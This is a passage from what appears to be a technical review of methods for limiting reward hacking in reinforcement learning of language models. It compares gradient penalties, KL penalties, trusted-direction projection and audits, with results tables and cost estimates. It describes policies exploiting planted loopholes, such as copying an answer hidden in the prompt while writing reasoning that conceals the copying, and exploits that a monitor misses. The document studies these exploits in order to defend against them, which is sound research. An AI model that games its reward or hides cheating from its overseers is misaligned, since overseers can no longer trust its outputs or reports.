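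Stopping every run when the gradient norm first rises would sometimes interrupt a genuine improvement. The rise can also be temporary, because the norm is low again once the policy has fully adopted the exploit. Using the norm as an alarm would require knowing how often it rises in runs without an exploit, which can't be learned from a single run with one.

### Tuning, seeds and scale

Ackermann and colleagues did not tune either penalty in the mathematics experiments. They used a KL strength of 0.05 and a gradient penalty of 0.001, which they describe as conservative values from their reward-model experiments. The KL setting may have been too strong for the rule-based reward and too weak for the judge. On AlpacaFarm, the best KL strength for the 1.5B model was 0.1, twice the value used on GSM8K.

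The comparison isn't set up to favour the gradient penalty. The penalty's good results at an untuned value suggest that it may be easier to use, but they don't show that it beats a well-chosen KL penalty.

On AlpacaFarm, the search for settings did not obviously favour the gradient penalty. For the 0.5B and 1.5B models, Ackermann and colleagues list three strengths for the gradient penalty and five for the KL penalty. For the 3B model, where the gradient penalty had its largest lead, they list only one strength for it, 0.003, against two for the KL penalty and three for resets. With only two KL values, however, the search may have missed the best one. The paper is also inconsistent about the 1.5B model, listing gradient penalty strengths of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 but elsewhere naming 0.03 as the best.

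Learning rates also differed between methods. Runs with the gradient penalty used $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and the others used $3 \times 10^{-6}$. In the reward-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues chose each method's rate from the same three candidates, using the 1.5B model. In the mathematics experiments, they tried both rates with the gradient penalty and with no penalty, but do not report doing so with the KL penalty. Separate tuning is a sensible way to compare each method at its best, but it makes the gradient penalty's own effect harder to isolate, because a two-thirds higher learning rate changes how fast the policy learns both the task and any exploit.

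The most striking results, the increase from 1.9% to 67.8% and the 3B win rate of 59.2%, are reported without the spread between seeds, as are the accuracies on MATH. The 0.5B results on GSM8K are less striking but more trustworthy because they use three seeds per method.

Ackermann and colleagues tested only small policies, with at most 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Pythia families. The exploit in the judge experiment was crude enough to spot by reading a few responses. A more capable policy might find a fluent exploit that is stable under small changes, and a preference for flat regions would not remove it. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their theory covers only certain kinds of reward hacking, and that users who rely too heavily on the method may miss others.

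In May 2026 the conference ICML still listed the paper as *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, but its revised title replaces "Prevents" with "Mitigates". The weaker verb fits the judge experiment, where the gradient penalty left accuracy 15 points below the result with the rule at 0.5B and 8 points below it at 1.5B. The revised abstract also drops the claim that reference resets implicitly use gradient regularisation, but it still says that the penalty prevents the policy from hacking the judge.

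No replication of these experiments by another group has turned up, nor has any report of the gradient penalty being used in a large production model. The personal project page *Using Gradient Regularization to Train Qwen-4B* describes an informal attempt with a somewhat larger model. Deng and colleagues ran what is apparently the only published outside test. They planted a loophole in a mathematics dataset and kept training after the policy had found it, and the gradient penalty only delayed the collapse.

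## Planted loopholes and the direction of updates

### An answer hidden in the prompt

Deng and colleagues took their loophole from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). The correct answer appears before each mathematics problem and can be disguised as a problem number. The checker compares the model's final answer with the solution, so a policy that copies the number earns the full reward without doing the mathematics.

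The copying is hard to see in the model's reasoning. In one response, the model multiplied 2! × 2! × 3! × 4, which is 96, but wrote 48, the answer in the prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore identified cheating by putting a wrong answer in the prompt and checking whether the model failed. Neither the length of the reasoning nor the KL divergence was useful for detecting cheating, because both changed in similar ways in cheating and honest runs.

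Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 of these problems and held out 1,498. The proxy reward included the loophole, and they measured true reward without it. Under plain reinforcement learning, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 updates. The gradient penalty and SAM delayed this only a little. True reward developed as follows:

| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
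|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

All three policies solved about half the problems at their best and none after two passes through the data, so training destroyed an ability the model had. After one pass, the gradient penalty and SAM had preserved much more of that ability than plain training, but the advantage was temporary. The peak scores are so close that stopping each run at its best point would have left almost no difference between the methods. With 1,498 test problems and one response to each, the standard error of a single score near 0.5 is about 0.013.

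The test is limited to one model, one dataset and one loophole, and Deng and colleagues call their workshop paper a preliminary study. They don't report the gradient penalty's strength, SAM's radius, any tuning of either, or the number of seeds. The penalty's strength matters because Ackermann and colleagues found their method sensitive to it. The learning rate of $10^{-5}$ was twice the one Ackermann and colleagues used with the penalty, and every run included a weak KL penalty, which the gradient penalty was meant to replace. A well-tuned gradient penalty might have delayed the collapse longer, or perhaps prevented it.

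The theory behind the penalty also fits this loophole poorly, because it concerns proxies that give very different scores to similar responses. Here the checker scores every final answer correctly, and a copied solution can have the same text as an honest one. Copying still earns the reward after small changes in wording, so it probably lies in a flat but wrong region of the reward, a case that Ackermann and colleagues leave open.

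### A toy model of delay

A toy model shows why a gradient penalty may only delay an exploit. Take the earlier policy with two possible responses, and let the one that pays 1 be an exploit, which the policy uses with probability $p = \sigma(x)$. The gradient of the average reward is again $p(1-p)$, so with a penalty on its square, training maximises

$$F = p - \gamma\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The gradient vanishes when the policy always uses the exploit, and the penalty vanishes with it. Full exploitation is therefore worth 1 with or without the penalty, and it remains the best outcome. To see whether training gets there, take the derivative with respect to $x$:

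$$\frac{dF}{dx} = p(1-p)\big[1 - 2\gamma\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\big]$$

The product $p(1-p)(1-2p)$ is largest at $p \approx 0.21$, where it is about 0.096. The bracket is therefore positive for every $p$ when $\gamma$ is below $3\sqrt{3}$, or about 5.2, and the exploit then always spreads to the whole policy. An exploit that starts at 1% takes about 20% longer to reach 50% with $\gamma = 2.5$ than without a penalty, and 2.4 times as long with $\gamma = 5$.

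A stronger penalty can stall the exploit. With $\gamma = 10$, a policy that starts out using the exploit in 1% of responses gets stuck at about 6%. But if the exploit starts in more than about 40% of responses, it still spreads to all of them. A legitimate skill with a reward of 1 follows the same equation, so a penalty strong enough to stall a rare exploit also stalls a rare skill.

The model assumes exact gradients and very small plain gradient steps. Its $\gamma$ multiplies the whole squared norm, so a value of 2.5 corresponds to 5 in the earlier formula with $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}$. The practical algorithm, which reuses old rollouts, would have no effect on such a simple policy. The model also rewards only one behaviour. In real training, the policy could learn either an honest solution or the exploit, and a delay can affect which one it ends up using.

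### Following trusted directions

Deng and colleagues propose controlling the direction of updates instead. They build on *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025). That paper takes the total change that reinforcement learning makes to a weight matrix, keeps only its largest component and rescales that component to the length of the whole change. According to Deng and colleagues, this one component captures much of the improvement in performance and moves in a nearly straight line during training.

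They compared the largest component at update 20 with the one at update 80. In a run without the loophole, the cosine similarity of the two directions averaged around 0.8, where 1 means the direction has not changed. In a run that exploited the loophole, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity was below 0.1 in the worst layers of some modules. They conclude that exploitation turns the model away from its normal learning path.

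But the exploiting run also switched from one behaviour to another during this period, while the clean run only improved at the same task. Learning a new, legitimate skill might change the direction of the updates just as much. A clean run that changes task halfway through would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment, fixes the permitted directions in advance:

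1. The trainer runs a small number of supervised steps on clean data.
2. For each weight matrix, the trainer takes the $K$ leading output directions $U$ and their sizes $s_1, \dots, s_K$ from the singular value decomposition of the resulting change $\Delta W$.
3. Each direction gets a weight equal to its share of the total size, $\alpha_i = s_i / (s_1 + \dots + s_K)$.
4. During reinforcement learning, the trainer replaces every gradient $G$ by

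$$G^{\parallel} = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K)\,U^{\top} G$$

Suppose the trainer keeps two directions of sizes 3 and 1, which gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If a gradient has a component of 4 along each of them and 10 in some other direction, the method scales these to 3, 1 and 0. The method removes the largest component, however much it would have raised the proxy reward.

The constraint covers only the output side of each matrix. A component of $\Delta W$ has an input direction, which determines what the layer responds to, and an output direction, which determines what it changes. A policy could still learn to respond to the hidden answer and pass it on through permitted output directions. The KL penalty on the prompt does almost the opposite, since it stabilises how the model processes the prompt but does not constrain the response.

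The constraint may be looser still if the optimiser is Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient separately. Suppose the only trusted direction is (0.96, 0.28). With a steady gradient along it, Adam moves both parameters equally far, so the step has a component perpendicular to the trusted direction that is almost half as long as the step itself. Projecting the finished step instead of the gradient would avoid this.

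The results are much better than those of the other methods:

| Directions kept | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With one direction, the proxy reward did not reach the level of full exploitation within 400 updates. With five or ten, Deng and colleagues report that the policy remained free of exploitation until update 200. Their batches contain 2,048 responses per update (256 problems with eight rollouts each), so two epochs take about 190 updates. The two-epoch scores therefore come from just before the end of the period for which they report no exploitation with five or ten directions. With that many directions, projection may only delay the exploit, as the gradient penalty did, though for much longer.

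The comparison also favours projection, which uses clean supervised data that the other methods did not get. A trainer with such data could use it in simpler ways, such as mixing problems without the hidden answer into reinforcement learning. A fair test would give every method the same clean examples. It would also include projection onto random directions, because limiting a model to a few directions of any kind might make it slower to discover an exploit. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right directions.

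### Why some knowledge of correctness is necessary

Clean data may be necessary. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that a method that uses only the checker's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers. Suppose a checker accepts answers A and B, but only one is correct. The rewards, gradients and gradient norms in a given run are the same whichever one it is, so training produces the same policy. If training makes B rarer, it reduces exploits if A is the correct answer, but loses correct answers if B is.

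The argument applies to a gradient penalty, a KL penalty and any other rule that uses only the policy and its rewards. It rules out a general guarantee, but such a rule may still succeed on a particular task. Ackermann and colleagues also assume that the true reward changes gradually between similar responses. This assumption adds information about correctness and could exclude one of the two worlds. Moya and colleagues say that their result does not contradict this theory or its experiments.

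They also tested the exact gradient penalty on a small simulated problem with eight prompts. Each prompt had 16 correct answers, 16 exploits and 16 rejected answers, all equally likely at the start. Training at penalty strengths of 0, 1 and 4 never reduced exploits while preserving correct answers, and training at strength 16 did so less than a quarter of the time. When they swapped the labels of the correct answers and the exploits, training without a penalty always did so, and training at strengths 4 and 16 never did. In a longer run with different features, exploits became more common both without a penalty and at strength 16. The features were chosen by hand, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a penalty would help a language model.

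Their own remedy uses audits, which check whether an accepted answer is correct. It computes the direction that makes the audited exploits more likely, removes the component along the reward gradient, and moves the policy opposite to what remains. For a small step, this doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows, so any probability that exploits lose goes to correct answers.

In one test, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right ending. With GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2%, which is the more useful result because a trainer who can audit everything could train on the true reward instead.

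Other methods combine gradients with a partial ability to recognise exploits. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) compresses the gradient of each response into a short vector and groups similar vectors. All responses in a group get the same label, based on a few inspected examples. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to absorb the exploit. The model may exploit the reward during training, and the developer removes the adapter before deployment.

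In experiments with synthetic environments, punishing the exploits that a monitor detected left high rates of exploits that it missed. The adapter method addresses this problem. Once the adapter was removed, the model exploited the reward less than with any of the alternatives tested and still did better on the intended task than the original model. In one environment, a response earned 1 point for a correct answer and, on questions about colour, another 0.1 for each word such as "indeed" or "actually".

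### What the KL optimum does to exploits

Li and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning makes exploits more common or only passes on those the model already had. At the theoretical optimum with a KL penalty, it only passes them on. Answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, so exploits make up the same share of the accepted answers to a prompt as before.

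Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly 40% of the time, uses an exploit 10% of the time and gives a rejected answer 50% of the time. At the optimum with $\beta = 0.25$, these rates become about 79%, 20% and 2%. Exploits are still a fifth of the accepted answers, but the model now produces them twice as often. Li and colleagues call this filtering, because training removes rejected answers without changing the mixture of accepted ones.

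The result holds for each prompt separately. Pooling all prompts can raise the share of exploits even under pure filtering, by 0.057 in their environment, because training adds the most accepted answers on prompts where the model used to fail, and exploits made up a larger share of accepted answers on those prompts. They therefore average the share over prompts, so any change from the starting value is a real departure from filtering.

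### How learning rate changes the outcome

Li and colleagues studied how actual training departs from the optimum, using the small transformer from their multiplication experiment. The model has 101,706 parameters and answers each of 64 problems with one of 100 two-digit strings. Before reinforcement learning, exploits made up about 13% of its accepted answers.

The checker accepted one wrong string per problem. In some runs each problem had its own wrong string, and in others all 64 shared the same one. The checker was therefore equally inaccurate by the usual measure in both cases. The table shows the change in the share of exploits, averaged over ten seeds:

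| Optimiser and learning rate | Exploit accepted on one prompt | Exploit accepted on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| Sampled GRPO, 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| Sampled GRPO, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| Plain gradient ascent, 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

With Adam's learning rate at 0.001, the universal exploit's share showed a small and uncertain increase, rising in five of the ten seeds. Raising the rate to 0.003 made the exploit dominant, and its share rose in all ten seeds. The checker's average reward rounded to 1.000 at both rates, so a trainer could not have used it to tell the runs apart.

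The number of prompts on which the exploit works matters because all prompts share the same parameters. When the checker rejects a string on one prompt, the reward is below the baseline, and the update makes the string less likely on the other prompts too. Updates from the other 63 prompts therefore counteract an exploit that works on only one, but no such updates occur when it works on all 64. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each prompt its own copy of the network. The number of prompts on which the exploit worked then made almost no difference, and with the universal exploit the copies kept an accuracy of 96%.

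A KL penalty moves training back towards pure filtering, which doesn't always help. Ordinary training made exploits rarer when they were accepted on only one prompt. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

Li and colleagues planted the exploits through supervised examples, and a shared exploit in their setting is one identical string. In a real model, a shared exploit is more likely to be a method, such as copying an answer from the prompt or confusing a judge with tags. Both methods work on nearly every problem, so they seem closer to the universal case, but no one has measured this in a language model.

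### Smaller steps as a defence

The Adam results give some support for using smaller steps. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the share of the universal exploit fell even though the checker's reward reached 0.997. Since the policy had learned to satisfy the checker, unfinished training alone does not explain the low share.

Slowing an exploit can have a lasting effect if honest answers can earn the full reward first. Consider one prompt with its own parameters and two accepted answers with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Under exact gradient ascent with very small steps, Li and colleagues show that the logarithm of their odds changes at a rate proportional to

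$$(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V)$$

where $V$ is the probability of giving any accepted answer. The more common answer gains on the other, and the change stops as $V$ approaches 1. If the correct answer starts ahead, it can fill most of the available probability before the exploit becomes common. Afterwards there is almost no gradient left to spread the exploit.

The loophole in Deng and colleagues' test did not allow this. Honest work solved about half of the problems, while copying raised the proxy reward to about 0.9, so the policy could still gain reward by switching to the exploit, however slowly it learned. Smaller steps delay that switch, which is useful only if someone checks the true reward before it happens.

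Small steps can also favour the exploit from the beginning. Moya and colleagues studied the limit of infinitely small steps in their simulated problem. Reward and correctness rose together when exploits made up a tenth of the accepted answers at the start, but when exploits made up half, correctness fell throughout while the reward rose. Lowering the learning rate could not have prevented that decline, because the steps were already infinitely small.

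There is also no obvious way to choose a safe learning rate without measuring true reward. Even at the lowest rate Li and colleagues tried with plain gradient ascent, the universal exploit took over completely. Repairing the checker was more dependable, provided the repair targeted the right error. Li and colleagues compared removing one universal exploit with removing 64 separate ones, which corrects the same number of the checker's mistakes. Removing the universal exploit raised accuracy by 8 points more than removing the separate ones at a learning rate of 0.001, and by 38 points more at 0.003.

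## Learning speed and computing cost

Restraining updates can slow learning as well as exploitation. Training can be slow because each update takes longer to compute, because the policy stops improving at a lower true reward, or because it needs more updates to reach a given true reward. The time to reach that reward is the number of updates multiplied by the time per update, so a penalty that makes each update take 10% longer saves time if the policy needs 10% fewer updates.

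The KL penalty adds little time to each update, but with a rule-based check it left the 0.5B model 8 points less accurate on GSM8K. The gradient penalty makes each update take longer. It raised final accuracy on MATH but did not speed up early learning.

Learning speed has to be measured by true reward, because a model can raise the proxy reward very quickly through an exploit, as happened when Deng and colleagues hid the answers in the prompts.

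### The cost of a second gradient

Ackermann and colleagues timed their MATH runs on eight Nvidia GH200 GPUs. Generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds on average, and the update took 60 milliseconds without the gradient penalty and 150 with it. The penalty makes the update 2.5 times as long, but lengthens the whole cycle of generating rollouts and updating by only 1.2%, or 90 seconds over 1,000 updates.

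The second forward and backward pass should double the update time, and saving and restoring the weights probably accounts for much of the remaining increase. A KL penalty needs only one extra forward pass, through the reference model.

The 60 milliseconds look too short for a whole batch. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 9 billion per token for a 1.5B model. Eight GH200s can perform at most about $8 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, which is enough for about 53,000 tokens in 60 milliseconds. That is about 50 tokens for each of the batch's 1,024 responses, including the prompt, but a worked solution usually takes hundreds. The figure may cover only one micro-batch, a portion of the batch processed separately to save memory.

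If generation takes time $G$ and an ordinary update takes time $U$, an update that takes 2.5 times as long adds a share of

$$\frac{1.5\,U}{G + U}$$

to each cycle. With $G = 7.4$ seconds and a more plausible $U$ of 1 second for the whole batch, the overhead would be 18%. The reported 1.2% is therefore best read as a lower estimate.

The overhead also depends on how the trainer organises the run. If a trainer makes 16 updates on each batch, as MiniMax did, the overhead is 17% even with the reported times. Short responses also increase the overhead, because they take less time to generate while the update still has to process the whole prompt. When Melo and colleagues trained a 7B model on four H100 GPUs, generation took only 55.5 of the 136 seconds in an average iteration. If gradient computation took up most of the rest, computing a second gradient would lengthen each iteration by about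 half.

Some systems generate rollouts and compute gradients at the same time on separate GPUs. In these systems, the penalty adds no time to the run as long as the GPUs that compute gradients would otherwise be waiting for rollouts. If those GPUs are already the bottleneck, the penalty slows the whole run almost as much as it slows the update.

The method takes little compute partly because it reuses rollouts. Ackermann and colleagues found that generating new rollouts for the second gradient almost doubled the running time. Importance weights would have required two more forward passes.

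### Memory and precision in larger models

The gradient penalty needs a saved copy of the weights, and it must keep the first gradient in memory while it computes the second. At two bytes per number, each of these takes 3 GB for a 1.5B model and 140 GB for a 70B model. A KL penalty also needs a second set of weights, for the reference model, so replacing it with the gradient penalty frees about enough memory for the saved copy, but not for the extra gradient.

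Large runs divide this data between GPUs. Ackermann and colleagues used a scheme called ZeRO 2, in which every GPU holds all the weights but only part of the gradient. The GPUs must exchange their parts of the gradient before perturbing the weights, and this exchange takes longer with larger models and slower connections between GPUs.

Numerical precision could add to the memory and computation required. The perturbation has a length of at most 0.01, spread over more than a billion parameters, so a typical weight moves by less than 0.0000003. In the 16-bit format common in training (bfloat16), neighbouring numbers around 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so most weights of that size would round back to their old value. Storing and using the weights in 32-bit precision avoids this, but doubles the memory needed for each copy of the weights and slows the computation.

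Kim and colleagues use the approximation described earlier, so they don't need the saved copy. Their training run with SAM at every tenth update took 16.87 hours, compared with 16.91 hours for plain GRPO, and used slightly less GPU memory. SAM can't have made training faster, so differences of this size are noise.

### Time to early stopping

Ackermann and colleagues also recorded how long each AlpacaFarm run with the 1.5B model took before early stopping. The three columns are the three complete repetitions, and each entry gives the running time and the win rate:

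| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 29.9 min, 25.1% | 41.1 min, 27.6% | 19.8 min, 38.5% |
| Reference resets | 32.9 min, 22.3% | 35.4 min, 27.1% | 14.8 min, 42.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 22.1 min, 28.3% | 8.5 min, 29.2% | 17.3 min, 40.2% |

The gradient penalty finished sooner and performed better than the KL penalty in all three runs, though the time saved ranged from 13% to 79%. In the third run, reference resets finished sooner and performed better than the gradient penalty. Resets also finished before the KL penalty in the second run, but with a win rate half a point lower.

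Time to early stopping is an imperfect measure of learning speed because it depends on when a policy stops improving. Suppose one policy reaches a win rate of 28% after 10 minutes and peaks at 30% after 40, while another peaks at 28% after 15 minutes. The second has the shorter time to early stopping, but the first reached 28% sooner and achieved a higher win rate. A short time can also be a sign of failure, because a policy that soon begins to exploit its reward peaks early.

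This problem matters less when one method is both faster and better, because that method must have passed the other's final level sooner. However, win rates change little near the peak, so measurement noise can still shift the stopping point by many updates. The gradient penalty's times differ by a factor of 2.6 between runs, which makes the exact size of its lead hard to trust.

The times also exclude the search for good settings. Trying three penalty strengths takes about three times as much computation as a single run, which far outweighs an overhead of 1%, or even 18%. The gradient penalty would save the most computation where an untuned penalty strength works, as it did in the mathematics experiments.

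### Does damping pay for itself with larger steps?

Part of the lead probably comes from the learning rate, which Ackermann and colleagues tuned separately for each method. The gradient penalty did best at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and the other methods at $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Because the penalty's best rate was the highest they tried, a higher one might have worked better.

Adam's step size is proportional to the learning rate, so the runs with the gradient penalty took steps two-thirds longer than the KL runs. If the KL runs had used the higher rate and followed the same path in three-fifths of the time, they would have stopped after 17.9, 24.7 and 11.9 minutes, and the gradient penalty would have been faster only in the second run. But the KL penalty did better at the lower rate during tuning, so KL runs at the higher rate would probably have ended with worse policies.

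This would mean that the penalty makes up for its extra computation by keeping training stable with longer steps. The theory for plain gradient descent doesn't predict this directly. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a penalty of $\gamma = 0.1$ halves the highest stable learning rate at the sharp optimum and lowers it by about a tenth at the flat one. Training with the penalty can therefore use longer steps only if the penalty has moved the policy to a flatter region, and it needs shorter steps while the policy is still in a sharp one.

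Another possible explanation is that the extra clipping of the two intermediate gradients, which is used with the gradient penalty, might make a higher learning rate safer. The unregularised policy may also do best at a low rate because it exploits the reward model sooner at a higher one, rather than because its updates become unstable. Running every method at every learning rate and plotting true reward against the number of updates would help separate these effects.

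CAPO provides clearer evidence that the benefits of damping can outweigh its drawbacks, because Melo and colleagues ran the same aggressive settings with and without the filter, and only the filtered runs stayed stable. The aggressive settings cut the number of responses thirtyfold but the running time only about sixfold, from about a day to about 4 hours. These times are for whole runs, not for reaching equal accuracy, but time would be expected to fall less than the number of responses because small batches generally use GPUs less efficiently. CAPO's estimates need about 2 GB of temporary memory, less than a reference model for a KL penalty would.

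Longer steps may also undo some of the protection against exploitation. In the toy experiment by Li and colleagues, a higher learning rate let the universal exploit take over. A method that keeps training stable at a high learning rate could let a policy learn such an exploit sooner.

### A smaller judge in exchange for a penalty

A trainer can also use computation to improve the reward, by running a larger judge, instead of computing a gradient penalty. In Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K experiments with a 0.5B policy, training took 84 minutes with the penalty and a 1.5B judge, and 88 minutes with a 4B judge and no penalty. The two setups reached about the same accuracy.

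The time saved is less than 5%, which ordinary variation between runs could explain. The small difference suggests that the penalty and the larger judge add similar amounts of computing time in this setup. The judge's replies were short, so its size had little effect on the total time. If the penalty added almost no time and a judge's running time grew in proportion to its size, the 4B judge would account for only about 6 of the 88 minutes. The penalty would save much more time if it replaced a judge that was far larger or wrote a long critique of every response.

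A smaller judge also leaves more GPU memory for the policy. But where a rule can check the answers, it uses less compute than either judge.

### Costs and effects compared

The table brings together the main methods. The effects on speed come from different models, tasks and hardware, so they are not a ranking.

| Method | Extra computation | Effect on speed | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
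| PPO-style ratio clipping | Almost none | Tight limits reduce collapse but lower accuracy | Accuracy and stability |
| KL penalty | One forward pass; memory for a reference model | Can lower final accuracy when the reward is reliable | True reward, running time |
| Reference resets | As for the KL penalty, plus a weight copy at each reset | Stopped before the KL penalty in two of three runs; long periods need many updates | True reward, running time |
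| Gradient penalty | Second forward and backward pass; saved weights and an extra gradient | Update 2.5 times as long; stopped before the KL penalty in three of three runs | True reward, exploitation, running time |
| SAM at every tenth update | Second forward and backward pass on those updates | Total time unchanged; too large a radius lowers accuracy | Accuracy, diversity, running time |
| CAPO | Last-layer estimates for each token | Iterations about 3% longer; up to 30 times fewer responses | Accuracy, stability, running time |
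| GRPO-SG | A weight for each token | Training 5–6% longer; higher accuracy | Accuracy, gradient norms, running time |
| Projection onto trusted directions | Clean supervised steps, one decomposition per matrix, then a projection of every gradient | One direction slows the rise in proxy reward; peak true reward no lower | True reward with one planted loophole |
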